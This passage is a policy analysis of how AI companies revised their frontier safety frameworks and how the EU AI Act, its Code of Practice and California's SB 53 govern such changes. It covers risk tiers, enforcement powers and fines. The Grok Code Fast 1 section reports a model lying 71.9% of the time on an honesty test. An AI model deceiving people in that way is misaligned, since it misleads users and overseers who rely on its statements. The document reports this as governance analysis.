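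The California law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company justified a weaker security rule by citing a new analysis of the threat, when it had actually failed to meet the old rule, the Attorney General could argue that the published justification was misleading. Proving this would probably require internal documents or a whistleblower, and the law protects some employees who come forward.

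### Three earlier revisions under the Code

The three tests below are counterfactual, because OpenAI and Anthropic made these revisions in April and May 2025, before the Commission published the Code. Each test assumes that the company had already signed the Code, that the duties were in force, and that the company made the change in its Code Framework.

#### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under the Code, OpenAI could still have made this change, but it would have had to record the new clause in a changelog, explain it, and send the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it. Since OpenAI announced the clause publicly, the procedure would have added little to what people knew.

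The state-of-the-art standard would not easily have stopped OpenAI either. By April 2025 Anthropic had a broader competitor clause, and Google had written that its own protections might depend on what similar companies did. Compared with these, OpenAI's clause would have looked relatively careful to the AI Office, because it committed OpenAI to remaining more protective than the other developer. The Office could have made the better, though untested, argument that permission to remove safeguards is not a method of mitigating risk, however many companies have it.

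It would have been harder for OpenAI to use the clause than to adopt it. A Code Framework must describe the safeguards that each risk tier requires, and the signatory must keep that description up to date. If OpenAI had lowered its safeguards after a rival's release, it would have had to update its Framework a second time, with another changelog and notice. It would also have had to explain in its next Model Report how it decided to proceed. Under Measure 4.2, it could have gone ahead only if the model's risks were still acceptable.

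Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to publish the clause and a justification. California's definition of catastrophic risk also weakens the usual reason for such clauses. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot treat a biological risk as outside the law because a rival's chatbot already gives the same help. SB 53 sets no limit on acceptable risk, so it would not have prohibited the clause.

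#### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The Code would have blocked this change, at least in the form OpenAI chose, because a signatory must have measurable risk tiers for harmful manipulation. A framework without them would have been incomplete, no matter what reasons OpenAI gave in the changelog or how promptly it notified the AI Office.

OpenAI's replacements mostly operate after release and would not have made up for the omission. The argument that persuasion is hard to test in advance would not have excused it.

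OpenAI could still have greatly weakened its treatment of persuasion by keeping the category but setting the tier so high that no model was likely to reach it for years, and by relying on a low-effort test. Whether the Code prevented this would have depended on what the AI Office considered appropriate and state-of-the-art.

California's law would probably not have restricted OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework. The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as large-scale death, injury or financial damage from a single incident of certain kinds, such as those involving weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. Political manipulation is not one of those kinds. If OpenAI had included persuasion in its California framework anyway, deleting it might have counted as a material modification, which would have required OpenAI to publish its reasons.

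#### Anthropic's insider-theft change

The Code would have exposed this change and probably blocked part of it. Anthropic made the change eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under the ASL-3 standard.

The AI Office would have learned of the change just before the launch. The table assumes that Anthropic confirmed the new version on the day it took effect. If Anthropic's board had approved it earlier, the notice deadline would have been earlier too.

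| Date in 2025 | What happened, or would have been due |
|---|---|
| Thursday 8 May | Last day to confirm the new version, if the Code's two-week deadline covers updates |
| Wednesday 14 May | Anthropic adopts version 2.2 |
| Wednesday 21 May | Last day to give the AI Office the full text |
| Thursday 22 May | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4 |
| Wednesday 28 May | Earliest launch under version 2.2, if the two-week deadline covers updates |
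| Friday 13 June | Last day to publish the change and a justification, under SB 53's 30-day rule |

The Office might have had only one day to read the new footnote, ask what it meant and decide whether to object. If Anthropic had confirmed the change on Friday 16 May, the notice would not have been due until 23 May, the day after the launch. California's deadline would have fallen three weeks after the launch.

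If the Code's two-week deadline for confirming a framework before release applied to updates, Anthropic's change would have been six days late. Anthropic would have had to postpone the launch to 28 May or launch under the previous version, which made a broader promise on insiders.

The wording mostly suggests that the deadline does not apply to updates. The deadline appears in Measure 1.1, on creating the framework, while Measure 1.3, on updating it, has none. Elsewhere the drafters mentioned updates when they meant to include them, as in Measure 1.4, which covers the framework "and updates thereof". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language summary, also gives the deadline only under creating the framework.

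The argument for a broader reading is that the deadline refers to "the model". A developer usually writes its framework once and releases many models under it. If the deadline applied only to the original text, it would have almost no effect after the first model. A developer could meet it with an old version and change the rules the day before launch, which would defeat the purpose of settling them in advance. The recitals favour interpretations that serve the Code's purpose.

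Under the broader reading, however, a developer that discovered a new danger ten days before launch could not add a protection to its framework without delaying the release. It could apply the protection and update the text later, but the restriction still suggests that the drafters did not have updates in mind. The narrower reading is probably correct, though the AI Office could say otherwise in guidance. Under a middle position, companies could update at any time, but each launch would be judged by the version they had confirmed at least two weeks before.

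The Code's security rules would have made more difference than its deadlines, because a signatory could hardly make security plans that completely ignored the insiders whom Anthropic's footnote excluded. It could promise background checks and tight access limits, and still admit that these might not stop a skilled and determined employee.

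## Separate voluntary and legal documents, August 2025 to mid-2026

The Code's rules on changes apply only to the Code Framework, so a company can revise its other documents without following them. In November 2025 the leading American developers still had one public framework each. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the Code with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and listed one document for each company. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published a second document to satisfy the law.

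### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. The company said it would use the framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and would keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The voluntary policy could go beyond the law or differ from it.

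The compliance document sets capability tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control by AI systems. It also describes how Anthropic approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. When Anthropic announced the document, it did not mention harmful manipulation, which the Code covers but California's law does not. By July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page about its voluntary commitments, listed manipulation among the risks in the compliance document. Anthropic may have added the risk later or just left it out of the announcement.

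Anthropic made its separate compliance document its framework under California's law, so the duties to follow a framework and to justify changes do not clearly apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic weakens or breaks that voluntary policy, its main legal risk in California is the ban on misleading statements.

### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy

Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy two months later, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do from those Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

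Anthropic's recommendations to all developers differ from its own commitments on security against theft. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the protection of model weights on five levels, and level 4 should stop theft by states. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 security for any developer whose model could help an expert team make a biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones, applied to more kinds of misuse.

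Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic no longer describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. They work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in version 3.0. Anthropic did not use the word "pause" in its announcement, but it explained in the policy's introduction that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

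Other changes in version 3.0 attracted less attention. Anthropic had split its threshold for AI research in two in March 2025, and it now kept only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year. It also dropped its promise to make an "affirmative case", at the lower threshold, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Finally, it removed radiological and nuclear weapons and the references to cyber operations from the policy.

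It gave no reason in the policy or the announcement for removing those risks. The changelog has two sentences on version 3.0, one of which refers readers to the announcement. A signatory could not easily defend such an entry under the Code's changelog rules.

#### New promises

Some of the new promises in version 3.0 come closer to a non-regression rule than anything in the Code. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says its measures may change but will stay "equally or more robust". It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its safeguards and assessing the remaining risk. After each report, it promises to follow the safeguards it described or disclose important deviations, and to try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

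The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is for Anthropic to find more ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty programmes find together. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and allows itself to change them, but says it will strive not to lower a goal simply because it failed to reach it. A law against weakening frameworks would also have to distinguish goals lowered for that reason from goals lowered for other reasons. Under version 3.0, Anthropic makes that distinction itself, and it can delete any of these promises in the next version.

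#### Rivals in version 3.0

The 2024 competitor clause let Anthropic start with strong safeguards and lower them if a rival had none. Version 3.0 starts with weaker commitments and adds to them in certain circumstances. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a "highly capable" model, one that passes the AI research threshold, it will delay work until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match them, and delay work if necessary. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay work to do so.

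One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, but only two of the rivals protect theirs well. Anthropic has no lead, and one competitor cannot make the safety case, so neither promise applies. This is also when competition puts the most pressure on safety commitments.

In such a case, Anthropic could justify going ahead by arguing that its model adds little to the existing danger. It would have to admit that the overall risk was high, compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe what it had done to press for regulation, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the decision themselves.

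#### What the Code still required of Anthropic

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy, but it has signed the whole Code, so Measure 4.2 still bars it from proceeding with a model whose systemic risks it judges unacceptable. This legal obligation may be weaker than the commitment Anthropic dropped, because the company defines what counts as acceptable.

The two sets of rules could conflict. Anthropic says it will acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. Under the voluntary policy, it could publish such a report and release the model anyway. Under the Code, it would also have to explain to the AI Office why the risks stemming from that model were acceptable, which would be harder after acknowledging in a Risk Report that they were significant.

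### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework would remain "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and would include practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of that approach to specific regulatory duties. It is the framework that California law requires OpenAI to publish. In the EU, it is only the public summary of OpenAI's Code Framework, and the Code requires OpenAI to give the AI Office the full text.

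The table compares it with the two companies' voluntary policies.

| | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 (voluntary) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (voluntary) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Four capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels | Three tiers each for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control |
| Required safeguards | ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons; public goals and reports for other risks | Safeguards at both levels | "Appropriate" measures, not listed by tier |
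| Rule on proceeding | Anthropic justifies its decision in a Risk Report; it promises delay in two competitor scenarios | No deployment at High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk; no further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Changes | Board approves after consulting the Trust; Anthropic publishes by the effective date | OpenAI may adjust requirements after a rival's release, if it acknowledges this publicly | Two boards or committees see material updates; OpenAI publishes reasons within 30 days |

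OpenAI took the top two weapons tiers in the legal document almost directly from the High and Critical levels of its voluntary framework. The legal document gives less detail about what happens when a model reaches a tier. In it, OpenAI says it may continue developing a model whose remaining risk is acceptable, but the document has no equivalent of the voluntary framework's halt on developing a Critical model. The legal document applies to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

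The Code requires more on both development and safeguards, and OpenAI may have included it in the full Code Framework. Californians have no second document of this kind, so for them these gaps are in the legal document itself.

OpenAI did not carry its competitor clause over into the public legal document. In that document, OpenAI says it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence.

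#### How OpenAI will change the document

Under section 7, OpenAI's safety and security heads, chief compliance officer, general counsel and senior executives can all propose changes to the framework, and the company's legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code. OpenAI does not state who gives final approval.

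OpenAI promises to publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of a material update, the same deadline as in California's law. Since the Code's rules cover every update, the AI Office should see every change to the Code Framework, while the public will see only changes that OpenAI considers material. The public document is a summary, so OpenAI could also drop a test or safeguard from the full text without having to change the summary.

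OpenAI will also assess the framework at least every 12 months. If it finds that it has not followed the framework, it will write and carry out a remediation plan and update the document "as appropriate". Neither this wording nor the Code rules out OpenAI changing the rule it broke.

### Companies without a known second document

Google updated its public framework on 17 April 2026 instead of adding a second one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI team member writing in a personal capacity, tentatively welcomed the apparent lack of a separate compliance document. Google may still have given the AI Office a fuller text.

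Google has only one public framework, so that document has to meet the legal minimum. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raises the recommended security for models with dangerous misuse capabilities, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the two groups that every signatory's Security Goal must cover. Google also promises to review the framework yearly, or sooner if something has "materially undermined" its adequacy or Google's adherence to it, which closely follows the Code's wording. Google does not credit the Code for either change, but the match is hard to explain otherwise.

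Google kept a good deal of freedom to consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This makes marginal risk an ordinary criterion for release rather than an exception. If Google relies on the same criterion in its Code Framework, the AI Office will have to decide whether the Code allows it.

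The rest of the industry is harder to compare, because a company's legal document need not be public in the EU:

- **xAI** published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It replaced the unfinished draft of February 2025.
- **Microsoft** has a voluntary policy that is also called the Frontier Governance Framework, according to METR (2025). Despite the shared name, Microsoft's policy predates the Code, while OpenAI wrote its document to comply with the law.
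- **Mistral AI**, which was missing from the December 2025 list by METR, must as a signatory write a Code Framework if it provides a model with systemic risk. Here the Code could create a commitment where the company had published none.
- **Meta** updated its Frontier AI Framework on 14 July 2025, four days after the Commission published the Code. Because it did not sign, it has no Code Framework to update, though California's law probably requires it to publish and follow a framework there.

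The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It described the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

### Which risks the law kept in the documents

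Since the Code specifies four systemic risks, a signatory should not be able to drop any of them altogether. The table separates biological and chemical weapons from nuclear and radiological ones because companies treat the two groups differently.

| Risk | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, legal | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, legal | Google, one public document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Two thresholds | Covered | Two levels | Three tiers | Two levels |
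| Nuclear and radiological | Removed in 2026 | Covered | Research category | Mentioned, but not named in any tier | Part of the weapons levels |
| Cyber offence | Removed in 2026 | Covered | Two levels | Three tiers | One level |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Covered | Removed in 2025 | "Exploratory", no tiers | One "exploratory" level |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for sabotage and automated research | Covered | AI self-improvement; other parts are research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Three levels |

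#### Cyber and nuclear risk at Anthropic

Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic might have removed nuclear, radiological and cyber risks from its voluntary policy because it now thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses. They added that cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy. Whatever the reason for the removal, the legal minimum kept all three risks in Anthropic's compliance document, as supporters of such a minimum would expect.

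In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher, who writes about the findings of the Midas Project, complains that Anthropic defined risk tiers in the compliance document without attaching binding safeguards. If so, the document would not by itself satisfy the Code, which requires a description of the safeguards at each tier. Anthropic may have supplied that description to the AI Office separately.

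Anthropic's conduct on cyber risk was stricter than its voluntary policy. By July 2026 it was giving selected partners and more than 40 other organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive security work. It also required security professionals to apply for access to certain cyber capabilities. A company can therefore keep managing a risk after removing it from its policy, but outsiders then have no published commitment to hold the company to.

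OpenAI's treatment of nuclear risk shows how little the heading of a risk category can require. OpenAI says that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. These are reasonable grounds for testing nuclear risk less, but the category still names nuclear risk while its specific tiers cover only biological and chemical threats.

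#### Manipulation at OpenAI

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Thirteen months later, its legal document included harmful manipulation, defined to include influence operations and election interference. The Code is almost certainly the reason, because the voluntary framework still left the risk out and California's law does not require developers to cover it.

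OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of developing it. It refers to a "risk tier" that may change substantially but does not describe one, though it gives three tiers for each of the other three risks. For those risks, it says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm. As in 2025, it argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand.

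That argument does not excuse OpenAI from defining measurable tiers. But the public document is a summary, and OpenAI may have described its manipulation tiers only in the full text. If the full Code Framework has no tiers either, it lacks required content. OpenAI's admission that it has no developed method for assessing the risk is more troubling than the missing table, because a summary can omit a table but the admission describes the company's actual practice.

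Google also calls its manipulation work exploratory, but it defines a level for it. A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. This threshold would be hard to measure, but it shows that a company can write one for a risk it does not yet understand well.

### Why companies wrote two documents

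Gallagher argues that Anthropic treated binding law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments". When Anthropic endorsed California's bill, it presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. To comply with the law, it then used a different document, which Gallagher found much thinner. She doubts that outside audits would help, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against that document would probably find that it had complied. She expects other companies to follow Anthropic's example.

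Her reading fits the ratchet effect, since Anthropic put its more demanding commitments in the document that it could rewrite freely.

Anthropic gives a different reason for the split. It wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the gravest dangers, such as threats to human existence, and says the law uses different definitions. OpenAI's legal document, for example, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A policy for extreme risks would become much longer if it had to cover every incident of that size. This is a good reason to have two documents, but it doesn't explain why the legal one should contain weaker safeguards for the risks that both cover.

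Gallagher's account explains the split between voluntary and legal documents better than it explains version 3.0. By February 2026 Anthropic already had a separate document for regulators, so the fear of a fine gave it little reason to weaken the voluntary policy as well. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic gave three other reasons: its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

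Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the competitive reason more bluntly, telling TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". His statement supports the first premise of the argument for law, that competition pushes companies to loosen their commitments, more directly than any of the earlier revisions do.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 and later became more positive, but they still thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The public promise to pause had made releasing such models more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They also feared other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adding Risk Reports or a roadmap.

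But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and the 2024 competitor clause already gave it a way to avoid doing so. They preferred an open change to a promise Anthropic would not keep, and noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. They also valued the new information about models Anthropic uses only internally. Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

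They consider it better to be honest about a weak commitment than to keep a strong one in name only. That is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to pause, but a promise can also change what a company does before it has to decide whether to pause. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biological requests. The roadmap is supposed to create similar pressure, though missing a goal no longer delays a release.

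### Loosening by interpretation

A company can also leave its framework unchanged but interpret it narrowly. Karnofsky said that under Anthropic's old policy there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not crossed certain thresholds, because declaring that it had might have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors continued. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

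The evidence often does not settle whether the risk is high or low. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company cannot show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards as a precaution in these cases, but another company could follow the same wording and wait.

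Gallagher describes three disputes in which critics accused other companies of interpreting their own rules too generously. The companies' replies are taken from her account.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires protections against misaligned behaviour for such models. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It told critics that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for such autonomy.

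On this reading, no model could clearly trigger the requirement until OpenAI had developed a test. Steven Adler and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the text was unambiguous. Gallagher complained that no independent body could settle such a dispute before a release.

California's law was already in force, but OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework. If the Preparedness Framework was then serving as OpenAI's framework under that law, a breach could have led to a fine. The Frontier Governance Framework has had that role since May 2026, and it contains no equivalent promise about misalignment safeguards for models with High cyber capabilities, so the same dispute today would concern a voluntary commitment.

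#### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to run new safety evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had carried out further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

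A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible, but she had no direct proof. Even if Google was right about the underlying model, a score more than twice as high looks like a material increase in performance.

Two months later, Google changed the rule. The earlier rule, as Gallagher quotes it, required a new assessment whenever an update brought such an increase. Version 3.1 of the framework requires one only if Google also believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google added a procedure for checking new model versions after further training, but it also gave itself more discretion.

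The added condition resembles the Code's standard for reassessing a model, which depends on whether a change undermines the case for the model's safety. Google's single framework may therefore have moved towards the legal minimum. It became stricter on insider security, where the Code's standard was higher, and looser on repeat testing, where the Code's standard was lower than what Google had promised. Neither GovAI's review of version 3.1 nor the framework itself describes the second change as a loosening.

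#### Grok Code Fast 1

In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Outsiders could check whether it kept to this limit. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher responded that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

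The Code would not have excused the release merely because the model was for coding. If Grok Code Fast 1 posed systemic risk, xAI already had to assess loss of control and show that the risk was acceptable. But the Code does not require a limit based on MASK, so xAI could have replaced that limit with another measurable tier and justified the new one.

Of the three companies, xAI had the most exact rule, so its departure was the easiest to prove. OpenAI and Google could argue about what "ambiguous" or "material" meant, while xAI had to claim that its numerical threshold did not apply. This gives companies a reason to define future thresholds in words, unless a regulator requires a number.

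## How the AI Office could respond to a weakened framework since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to use those powers, as well as hold discussions, when a signatory weakens its Code Framework.

Suppose a signatory that already sells a capable model in the EU adopts a weaker version of its framework. It replaces its uplift trials with a written biology quiz and deletes its promise to filter dangerous biology requests, although it leaves the filters on for now. The signatory sends the AI Office the full text and a changelog within five business days, as Measure 1.4 requires, and explains that the trials had taught it little.

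### Questions, documents and tests

The Office would probably begin with talks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, "technical compliance dialogues" are the Office's first tool of choice, and it may use formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. It has held such talks since the duties began to apply in 2025, and it planned to continue or even intensify them after August 2026. A company faces no penalty for refusing to change its position in these talks. If it agrees to bring back the trials, outsiders may never learn that it had dropped them.

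If talking failed, the Commission could send a request for information under Article 91. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and the fines for a bad answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The purpose must be to check compliance with Article 53 or 55, so the Office could not simply demand to know why the framework is weaker than last year's. But it could ask for the results of every past uplift trial and the internal papers behind the change, as evidence of whether the company still evaluates its model properly.

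The Code sets no standard for the reasons a company gives in a changelog, but a misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine. If the trials had in fact produced clear and worrying results, the company would have to hand them over or risk a fine.

The Commission could also test the model under Article 92. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can do this when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, issues a "qualified alert" about systemic risks. The Office can appoint experts from the panel and request access to the model, including its source code.

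In the example, those experts could run the trial that the company had dropped. Their result would be about the model, not the framework. If novices did no better with the model than without it, the Commission would have little to object to, no matter how much the company had cut from its framework. If they did much better, the Commission would have grounds to go further. A serious trial takes months, and the model would normally stay on sale in the meantime.

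Other people can also prompt the Office to look into a framework. Businesses that build products on a model have a right under Article 89 to complain that its provider has infringed the Act, but they are badly placed to complain about a framework because only the AI Office receives the full text. Employees know more, and they can report illegal conduct confidentially through a whistleblower tool that the Commission opened when enforcement began, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had asked for such a channel a year earlier.

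### What Article 93 leaves out

Once the Commission has its evidence, it can ask the company to do something. The European Commission's *Article 93* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, allows it to request that a provider, "where necessary and appropriate":

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) put mitigations in place, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU;
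- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 53 covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Point (a) of Article 93(1) applies to these two articles but not to Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can therefore tell a company to fix a copyright policy that breaks the Act, but it has no equally direct power over risk assessments. To have a risk assessment fixed, it must first evaluate the model and find a serious concern.

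Under point (b), the Commission could require the company to keep its filters after a worrying evaluation, because filters are a mitigation measure. Point (b) does not clearly cover the uplift trial, which measures risk. Point (c) has no evaluation condition, so on its wording the Commission could ask the company to restrict the model straight away. But the Commission would struggle to show that taking a model off the market is a necessary and appropriate response to a missing test.

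Recital 164, in the Act's preamble, suggests a broader power. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it describes the obligations on these providers as enforceable through requests for appropriate measures, "including risk mitigation measures in the case of identified systemic risks", and does not distinguish between Article 55 and the other duties. The Commission could cite it to support a broad reading of Article 93, but a recital cannot create a power that the article does not grant.

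#### Binding commitments

Article 93 also contains the enforcement rule that comes closest to preventing providers from weakening their safety commitments. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and close the matter.

In the example, the company might offer to keep its biology filters at their present strength for as long as the model is on sale. Once the Commission had made that promise binding, it would be stronger than anything in the Code, because the company could no longer escape it by editing its framework.

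It would also be narrow, because the company has to make the offer, the promise has to concern mitigation, and the decision binds only that company. Whether the company could be penalised for breaking the promise is not entirely clear either. The Act penalises failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a company could argue that the Commission never requested a measure the company had volunteered.

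### What the Commission could fine

The Commission can fine a provider only for intentionally or negligently doing one of four things, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

| Punishable act | What it would mean in the example |
|---|---|
| Infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act | The company tests or protects its model so poorly that it breaches Article 55 |
| Failing to comply with an Article 91 request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | It withholds the old trial results |
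| Failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 | It switches off the filters after the Commission has told it to keep them |
| Failing to give access for an Article 92 evaluation | It keeps the panel's experts away from the model |

The list does not include weakening a framework, breaching the Code, or breaching the developer's own framework. Breaching the Code is not on it because the Code is voluntary and not a provision of the Act. The Code requires signatories to follow their frameworks, so a signatory that ignores its framework breaches the Code. That breach is evidence that the company may also be infringing Article 55, but the Commission would still have to prove the infringement.

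The AI Office could have strong evidence against a signatory that departs from its own framework. A signatory relies on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, so if it departs from the Code it needs other proof. In its framework, the company also sets out what it thinks keeps the risk acceptable. If it switched off its filters while its framework still required them, it would have to explain why it did not need a safeguard it had called necessary.

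Editing the framework first makes this easier for the company, but the AI Office still has the earlier version. The Office could point out that in January the company thought the filters were needed, and ask what had changed by March. New evidence about the risk would be a good answer, but if the company could point only to a new competitor, the Office could reasonably treat the change as a sign of negligence.

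Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account the company's commitments under the Code. Latham & Watkins expected this to help signatories, which is the natural reading for a company that kept its commitments. The article does not limit commitments to lowering a fine, so the Commission might try to hold broken ones against a company.

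### If the developer leaves the Code

If the company in the example withdrew from the Code the day before it revised its framework, it would no longer owe the Office a changelog or five-day notice, and it would not need risk tiers for all four specified systemic risks. Its duties under Article 55 and the Commission's powers would stay the same.

The provider would then have to prove its compliance by other means. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the provider's measures with the Code's, which would in effect require it to list what it no longer does. But the analysis would not compare those measures with the provider's previous framework, so it might not show that the provider had dropped a promise that went beyond the Code.

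A company that left the Code could also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, including questions about modifications throughout a model's life. The Commission presents this as a practical consequence of knowing less about what such providers do. For a company that wants to make only one change, the extra scrutiny probably outweighs the benefit of leaving. Leaving makes more sense for a company that objects to the Code as a whole, as Meta did when it refused to sign.

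### What the Commission did between August and December 2026

In the days before the new enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission's leaders to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor companies, while the Code's drafters had wanted a safety unit of 100 people.

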